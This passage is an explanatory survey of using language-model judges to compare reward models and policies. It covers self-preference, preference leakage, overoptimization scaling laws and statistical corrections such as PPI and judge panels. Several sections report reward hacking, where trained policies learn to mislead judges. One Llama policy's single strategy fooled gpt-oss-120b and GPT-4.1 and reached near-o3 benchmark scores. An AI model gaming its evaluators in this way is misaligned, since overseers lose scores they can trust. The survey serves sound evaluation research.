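These reversals may partly reflect differences in answer quality. The method assumes the two raters are right that the answers are equal, but their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. The comparison pairs can't rule this out because they contain none of the judge's own answers. If most judges would also have rejected Claude's answers in the pairs where it judged its own answers, Claude's low figure would show agreement with them rather than special harshness towards itself. Having the other models judge the same pairs could settle this.

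### When kinship changes a reward-model comparison

Most comparisons of reward models train copies of one policy, so every trained policy belongs to the same family. A judge's bias for or against that family therefore affects them all about equally. So does a bias that arises because the judge is related to the anchor. AlpacaEval is an extreme case, since the same model is both judge and anchor.

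In the invented example, the policies from methods A and B won 40% and 42% against the anchor. Suppose the judge also favoured the anchor by 0.27 in log-odds, about the size of the same-family effect in Awuni and colleagues' simplest regression. The win rates would fall to 33.7% and 35.6%, but their order would stay the same and the gap would barely change.

The ranking may be wrong when one policy is more closely related to the judge than the other. If method A had used a policy from the judge's family and method B had not, the same preference would raise A's 40% to 46.6% and leave B at 42%. Comparisons between laboratories often have this problem, because one group trains a Qwen policy, another trains a Llama policy, and both report scores from the same judge. An average lift of 6.7 points exceeds eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a recent AlpacaEval top ten, where the median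 gap was 1.1 points.

Family relationships between models also matter for the scorers under test, since Malik and colleagues found a family preference in reward models. This preference makes little difference in best-of-N selection from a single policy, because that policy wrote all N answers, but it could change the result if the candidates came from several models.

Two policies trained from the same starting point can also develop different styles, and one may end up writing text that is more predictable to the judge. If familiarity does lead judges to favour their own answers, that policy would gain an advantage even though both belong to the same model family. Researchers with access to the judge's token probabilities can check for this by comparing the average log-probability of each policy's answers. A large difference would be a warning, but it wouldn't prove bias, because the more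 predictable answers might also be better. The risk is greater if the judge, or a closely related model, also supplied the training data.

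## What happens when a policy is trained on verdicts like the judge's?

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts, or on similar ones, can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which raises its win rate whether or not its answers improve. In a 2026 experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored about 90% on a creative-writing benchmark with outputs that misled the judge. Judges have been much harder to mislead when they could compare each answer with a reference.

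### How a judge's preferences come back to it

Some projects use a language model to label the preference pairs for the reward model, then use the same model or a closely related one to judge the trained policy. As with length bias, any preference that the labels and the judge share can raise the win rate without improving the answers.

In half of the experiments in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b supplied the reward for small Qwen policies answering medical and scientific questions, and gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, graded the results. The policies got better grades in 7 of 8 comparisons when gpt-oss-20b rated each requirement from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, even though its verdicts were less accurate. Ratings produce fewer ties, which gives the training algorithm more information, but they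 could also pass on more of any preference that the two gpt-oss models share. The grades can't show which of these explains the improvement.

### When the gold-standard score turns down

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on this problem. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold-standard scorer in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimized policies against each small reward model and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

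They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. With d as the square root of that divergence, these formulas fit the gain in the gold-standard score:

best-of-N: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early improvement, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, and the gain is highest at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. With about 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gain has fallen to 0.75.

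Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. They assume that the true qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of preference pairs, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 3,000 pairs to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 24%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard scorer and Qwen3 reward models fit this square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern closely.

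Neither study can detect a mistake that the gold-standard scorer and the reward model share. Gao and colleagues also noted that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for policies that could.

### A high gold-standard score earned by misleading the judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* repeated the experiment in March 2026 with much stronger models. The gold-standard scorer, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to imitate its ratings. Some of these judges gave a rating immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges had also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200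 steps.

Judges that did not reason led to reward hacking at every judge size. Most policies trained with them eventually got the maximum reward of 9, while their gold-standard scores fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent the fall either.

The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (Krippendorff's alpha) and what happened to the policies.

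| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement | Gold-standard score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gpt-oss-120b's rubrics | 0.897 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.860 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 0.893 | Keeps rising |

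Judges' agreement on fixed answers didn't predict how well policies trained on their verdicts performed, just as reward models with equal accuracy can produce unequal policies. Imitating the gold-standard scorer's reasoning made a difference, and so did the amount of reasoning. Policies did better with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 980 tokens per verdict than with versions that wrote 200 or 43.

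Training with the reasoning judges produced policies with high gold-standard scores. But when the researchers read the Llama policy's outputs, they found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked. It used the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the judge's prompt several times to counter the strategy, but it still misled gpt-oss-120b.

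The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard v2, where the prompts were different and the judge, GPT-4.1, compared pairs of answers instead of rating them singly. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 and just below o3, and 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The Qwen-based policies did not reach comparable scores, so this kind of training doesn't always produce a strategy that works so well elsewhere.

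In the older experiment, the falling gold-standard score was a warning. Here the policy misled the gold-standard scorer too, so the score didn't fall. A judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also acquire its weaknesses, and a policy that exploits one would then exploit the other. That would explain why imitating the reasoning mattered so much, although the experiments don't test this directly.

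### Preference leakage

A policy can also get an inflated score without any misleading strategy, because the model that generated its training data is related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect preference leakage. The policy learns features such as style and formatting from the data, and the judge gives higher scores to answers with those features. Leakage differs from self-preference in that the judge is scoring another model's answers.

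The researchers distinguish three relationships between the model that generates the data and the judge: they can be the same model, one can be a further-trained version of the other or trained on its outputs, or they can belong to the same model family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B learned to imitate one set of answers each, and the same three large models then judged the resulting policies against one another. For each policy in a pair, the researchers calculated

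(win rate from the related judge − average of both judges' win rates) / average of both judges' win rates

and averaged the two results to get the leakage score. If the policies are equally good and the judges' biases are equally strong, a score of 23.6% means that each policy wins about 62% with its related judge and 38% with the other.

These are the scores for Mistral policies with data from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2:

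| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model made the data and judged | 23.6% |
| Data came from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, but it only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The DPO result is the most relevant to reward-model training. The large model chose between answers instead of writing them, so the policy had less of its style to copy. Under the same assumptions as before, 5.2% corresponds to a win rate of 52.6% instead of 50%. If method A in the invented example had used human labels and method B the judge's labels, leakage of that size could account for B's two-point lead. If both methods had used the same labels, leakage would probably have helped both.

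For GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3, the leakage score was close to zero (−0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen). This doesn't prove that those judges were fair, because the score only compares them with each other. It would also be zero if both favoured the same policy to the same degree.

There is better evidence that style accounts for some of the preference. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

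### Why a reference answer makes a difference

Using one model for both the reward and the final test doesn't always cause trouble. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer factual questions with a single name or term. They used Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether each answer matched a reference, both during training and in the test. To check for reward hacking, they compared its verdicts with human labels on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. They also ran five other judges on the same answers.

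| Judge | Agreement with people, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (also supplied the reward) | 89% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 83% |

If the policies had been exploiting Qwen's mistakes, Qwen's agreement with people should have fallen. It rose by six points, which could be chance with samples this small, but a large fall is unlikely. The judges' only errors were rejecting right answers, and a policy can't raise its score by giving more answers that the judge wrongly rejects.

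The sample after training contained only 36 wrong answers, so Qwen could still have been accepting as many as 8% of wrong answers. On the Natural Questions test, the Qwen2.5-7B policy's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 34.1%. Even if Qwen had accepted 8% of the policy's wrong answers after training and none before, about 7 of those 12.7 points would remain.

A judge with a reference answer has an easier task because it only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing. The policy also has little room to persuade the judge if it is only allowed to write a name. Without a reference, the judge has to decide whether an answer is plausible, and a policy can make wrong answers more plausible.

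*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows this on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge supplied the reward, its acceptance rate for a small policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted solution had correct steps until the end, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Rewards based on the correct answers raised a larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, whereas no judge produced a detectable gain. For the small policy, even correct rewards brought no clear gain, so the judge doesn't fully explain that policy's lack of progress.

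Stronger models can have the same problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseline policy, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, that learned mathematics from the verdicts of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. With rewards from an answer key, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. The researchers could see when the baseline began to decline only because they had the correct answers, and on open-ended tasks a team that watched only the reward would have kept training.

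### Which safeguards help

**A judge from another family** reduces preference leakage, but it may share mistakes with the judge used in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Qwen and Llama policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". With strict judges from four laboratories, the Llama policies stopped giving 89–98% of the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that they had known before training. The judges had rejected many correct answers about these capitals during training, and the policies learned to avoid the whole category. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. When the two policies were trained on a majority vote of five judges, they still refused to give 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

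An independent judge can catch some of the errors that the training judge accepts. On training questions, the judge that supplied the reward accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the policies had mostly memorized those wrong answers for individual training questions. An independent judge is therefore most useful for catching errors that the training judge doesn't share with other judges, but those errors may hardly affect a test on new prompts.

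The Liu result, from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, is the strongest evidence against this safeguard. Changing the judge, the prompts and the format did not expose the Llama policy's reward hacking. OpenAI developed both judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the result doesn't establish that a judge from an unrelated developer would have missed it too. But it does show that a high score from a second language model isn't enough to rule out reward hacking.

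That experiment supports the use of **human spot checks**, since the researchers discovered the problem by reading the outputs. If a strategy appears in a share q of a policy's answers, the chance of missing it in n randomly chosen answers is (1 − q)ⁿ, assuming the reader would recognize it. Reading fifty answers would almost certainly reveal a strategy the policy always uses, but would miss one that appears in 5% of answers about 8% of the time, and one that appears in 1% about 61% of the time. The check has to use the final policy, because the gold-standard scores in the Liu experiment began to rise quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

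People can also check the judge's ratings. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three authors rated 150 responses without knowing the judge's scores, the model or the training step. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (alpha of 0.786 compared with 0.807). This is useful evidence that the judge is reliable on the kinds of response they sampled, which came from several stages of training.

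Testing a judge on very few examples can mislead, especially if researchers also use those examples to improve it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set included those 15 cases and the verdicts on them didn't change, the judge matched human labels on about 41% of the other 39.

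**Tasks with checkable answers** give the strongest protection because a persuasive wrong answer still fails. The Liu result concerns tasks without such answers, so it doesn't weaken this protection. When Yue and Vance showed their Qwen judge the reference answers, the resulting policies kept answering the questions about former states. Even with an answer key, the overall score can hide a problem. Policies trained on their strict judges' verdicts withheld about as many known answers as policies trained with equally frequent random rejections, and only a breakdown by type of question showed that they had stopped answering nearly a whole category.

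Checkable tasks also cover only part of what people want from a policy. Good results in mathematics don't show that a policy writes better poems, so a comparison of reward models for creative writing still needs human readers.

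## How can a comparison be corrected for judge error?

Researchers can correct a judge's win rate by having people label a sample of the same comparisons. The correction removes much of the judge's average bias but often leaves a wide margin of error. It can also be in the wrong direction if the labelled answers come from a different policy. In most tests, using a judge's verdicts reduces the number of human labels needed by less than half. Adding judges helps little, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

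### From the reported win rate to the corrected one

Suppose a judge compares a new policy's answers with an old policy's, there are no ties, and people's verdicts count as the truth. The judge's sensitivity is then the share of the new policy's real wins that the judge also calls wins, and its specificity is the share of the new policy's real losses that the judge also calls losses.

The judge reports a win for the new policy either when it recognizes a real win or when it mistakes a real loss for a win. If θ is the true win rate,

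reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. The table shows three cases with a judged win rate of 60% and a judge sensitivity of 0.85.

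| Specificity | Calculation | Corrected win rate | Judge's overall agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.65 | 62% | 83% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.55 | 55% | 78% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.45 | 44% | 71% |

In the last case, the old policy is better, but the judge prefers the new policy in 40% of the comparisons where the old policy's answer was better. This could happen if the new policy wrote longer answers or had learned to exploit the judge.

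If both hit rates are 0.80, a reported win rate of 60% is corrected to 0.40 / 0.60, or 67%. A judge with equal hit rates pulls every win rate towards 50%, which understates the winner's lead but keeps the order. The order can be reversed only if the hit rates are unequal, and you can't tell whether they are from a single agreement figure. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 85% agreement can still be off by 15 points in either direction. Without further information, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

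Lee and colleagues also describe a version for more than two outcomes, which can handle ties.

### How much uncertainty the correction adds

The hit rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Let r be the reported rate on n prompts, a the sensitivity measured on m₁ real wins, and b the specificity measured on m₀ real losses. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

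[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

In the middle case in the table, with 500 prompts, 100 labelled wins and 100 labelled losses, the uncorrected 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, while the corrected 55% has one of about 13. Unlimited judge verdicts would reduce the corrected margin only to 10 points, because the human labels cause most of the uncertainty. The correction also divides by 0.55, which nearly doubles every error.

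Using only human labels on 200 random comparisons would have given a margin of error of 7 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than human labels alone. For two equally good policies and a judge with equal hit rates, both rates must exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier.

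The intervals seem reliable. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to estimate the Arena win rates of six older chatbots, and measured the judge's hit rates on a random tenth of the human votes. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish two policies trained with different reward models.

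### Why the labels must cover the policies under test

Measuring a judge's hit rates once and reusing them for every policy saves money on labelling, but it can make the comparison badly wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead in points, with 95% intervals.

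| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| One set of hit rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate hit rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |

Using the same sensitivity and specificity to correct both models' results made a wrong result worse, and the interval still excluded zero. Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on Qwen's answers but only 1.09 on Gemma's, where random guessing would give 1. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were then too wide to be useful.

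Checking that the two models have equal hit rates gives only limited protection against a misleading shared correction. In mathematics, the difference between their hit rates was small enough to be due to chance, and Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

One reason hit rates are unequal is that judges share mistakes with the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes led judges to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models related to the judge. The paper recommends measuring errors separately for each pair of model and judge.

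Training creates the same problem within a single policy. Suppose a team measures the judge's specificity as 0.80 on answers from before training, and the policy then learns to mislead the judge, which lowers the specificity on its answers to 0.60. Correcting a reported 60% with the old specificity gives 62%, but the true rate is 44%. The labeled answers therefore have to come from the final policies.

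The number of labels the correction needs depends on how the policies are compared. If a judge compares each of two policies with an anchor, each policy needs its own labelled sample. If the judge compares the two policies directly, one sample is enough, because every labelled pair contains an answer from both.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's hit rates in the estimate and lets them vary between groups of answers. This could help if a judge is more reliable on coding prompts than on poems, but it requires labels for each group.

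### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no hit rates. The researcher takes the judge's win rate on many prompts, then subtracts the judge's average error on a few that people have also labelled:

corrected rate = judge's rate on many prompts − (judge's rate − people's rate on the labelled prompts)

Suppose the judge prefers the new policy on 1,200 of 2,000 prompts, or 60%. On another 200 prompts, chosen at random, both people and the judge give verdicts:

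| | Judge prefers new policy | Judge prefers old policy |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer new policy | 96 | 14 |
| People prefer old policy | 26 | 64 |

The judge picks the new policy on 122 of these prompts (61%), and people pick it on 110 (55%). The judge's rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected rate is 60% minus 6 points, or 54%.

A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

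corrected rate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on many prompts − judge's rate on the labelled prompts)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The λ with the smallest variance depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. Here it is about 0.55. The same invented data give these results:

| Method | Win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 60.0% | ±2.1 (ignores judge error) |
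| 200 human labels alone | 55.0% | ±6.9 |
| Correction with hit rates | 53.3% | ±10.1 |
| PPI | 54.0% | ±6.5 |
| PPI++ | 54.4% | ±5.7 |

The new policy wins with confidence only when the judge's error is left uncorrected. PPI++ gives the narrowest valid interval, and matching its width with human labels alone would take about 295 labels instead of 200.

The ranking of the methods holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than the correction with hit rates. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method beats PPI++ in this setting, where each verdict has two possible values and people label a random sample.

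PPI depends more on the labelled sample being random, however. If the team labels only difficult prompts, the judge's average error there may not match its average error elsewhere. The hit-rate formula stays unbiased when the labelled sample contains a different share of real wins, provided that the hit rates are the same. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that PPI becomes biased in that situation. A team that can label a random sample of its own test prompts has little reason to accept the hit-rate formula's wider interval.

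PPI++ can't make up for a very poor judge either. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly showed Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8.

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena are harder to correct because earlier votes can influence which models people compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI to this case. A better judge lets the leaderboard choose fewer comparisons at random. But the paper proves that, unless the judge is perfect, the leaderboard must keep collecting random human comparisons to maintain the usual precision.

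### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit of a judge as a multiplier on the number of human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, the multiplier is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

even with unlimited verdicts. Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the models they judge. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² is at most one half and the multiplier at most 2. The judge then saves at most half of the labels.

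If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge misgrades 10% of its answers, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model. A "wrong" verdict is then weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

The theorem compares the judge's agreement with the model's score, which is less natural for win rates. A judge with 80% agreement doesn't meet the condition when the policy wins only 55% of comparisons. The general limit still applies, though, and for two equally good policies and a judge with equal hit rates, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

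| Judge's agreement with people | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 119 labels |
| 80% | 156 labels |
| 85% | 196 labels |
| 90% | 278 labels |

In early tests, GPT-4 agreed with humans about 70% of the time when comparing closely matched chatbots. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human preferences in a large set of chatbot comparisons. For policies that differ only in their reward model, using a judge may therefore help no more than collecting a fifth more human labels.

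Dorner and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the limit. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below 2 for all six chatbots. On MMLU, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Having the judge output a probability to reflect its uncertainty helped a little.

The limit is looser when judging is much easier than answering, as it can be when the judge has a reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the multiplier can reach 4.

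### Panels of judges

A panel replaces one judge's verdict with the majority vote of several. If their errors were independent, a large panel of mediocre judges would be very accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how far real panels fall short of this. Correlated errors reduce what each extra vote adds, as they do with repeated votes from one judge. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes.

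Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6.

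A panel of nine judges got 72.0% of the items right, against 71.8% for its best member. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have got about 94% right. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. On pairs of answers from RewardBench, the nine judges' votes were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

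Some of those shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. But adjusting for that disagreement explained only a small part of the shortfall. Giving better judges more weight didn't help much either.

A panel can still reduce the risk of picking a poor judge when a researcher doesn't know which one is best. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on the second, and identifying them required human labels. Kohli notes that an earlier study by Verga and colleagues, which favoured panels, compared them with the average judge.

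Researchers can also predict whether a panel will help. Yang and colleagues used the correlation between a judge's repeated votes to predict how accurate the majority vote would be. Their predictions were typically off by less than 1 point, compared with 8 or 9 points when they assumed the votes were independent.

Judges with a different design might make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in September 2026 with a decision model, which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, and added a second in October. They compared the two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much but were often no more accurate.

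The two kinds of judge also tended to make the same errors. On Jev's most confident errors in the rating-scale tests, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

This limits what a cascade can achieve. In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to an expensive one. The cascade can beat the expensive judge only if the cheap judge keeps and correctly decides cases that the expensive judge would have got wrong. With the three language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test answers. Majority votes were no better. Cascades did save money. With Jev as the first judge, they matched the best language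 model for under half its cost on seven of nine test sets in the main experiment.

On six of the seven rating-scale test sets, Jev and the language models all gave lower ratings than people did. The judges may share these errors because their instructions left out conventions that the human raters followed. Human labels would reveal such a gap whatever its cause, and both corrections work whether the verdict comes from a single judge or a panel's majority.

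### What a paper needs to report

A reader needs only a few numbers to redo the correction for one comparison. In the PPI example, the judge's count of 1,200 wins in 2,000 prompts and the four counts in the small table are enough to reproduce every estimate and margin. An agreement rate of 80% would not be enough, because it doesn't show which policy the errors favoured.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
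|---|---|
| The judge's wins, losses, ties and unreadable outputs for each comparison | Gives the uncorrected rate and shows how the paper handled ties and failures |
| Counts of human verdicts against judge verdicts, separately for each policy or direct comparison | Gives both hit rates, the judge's average error and λ |
| How the team chose the labelled prompts, and whether the answers came from the final policies | Shows whether the correction applies to this comparison |
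| Who supplied the labels, how many people judged each pair and how the team settled disagreements | Defines what counts as the truth |
| Verdicts prompt by prompt, including each panel member's vote | Lets the reader compare policies on the same prompts and measure shared errors |
| The correction method and the sources of error its interval includes | Separates uncertainty about prompts, labels and repeated judge runs |

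The paper also has to identify the judge precisely. Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of the model version, chat template, rubric, generation settings, the program that reads the verdict and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these makes a new judge, whose hit rates may differ. The rule for unreadable outputs matters too. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so correcting those results would require running the experiment again.
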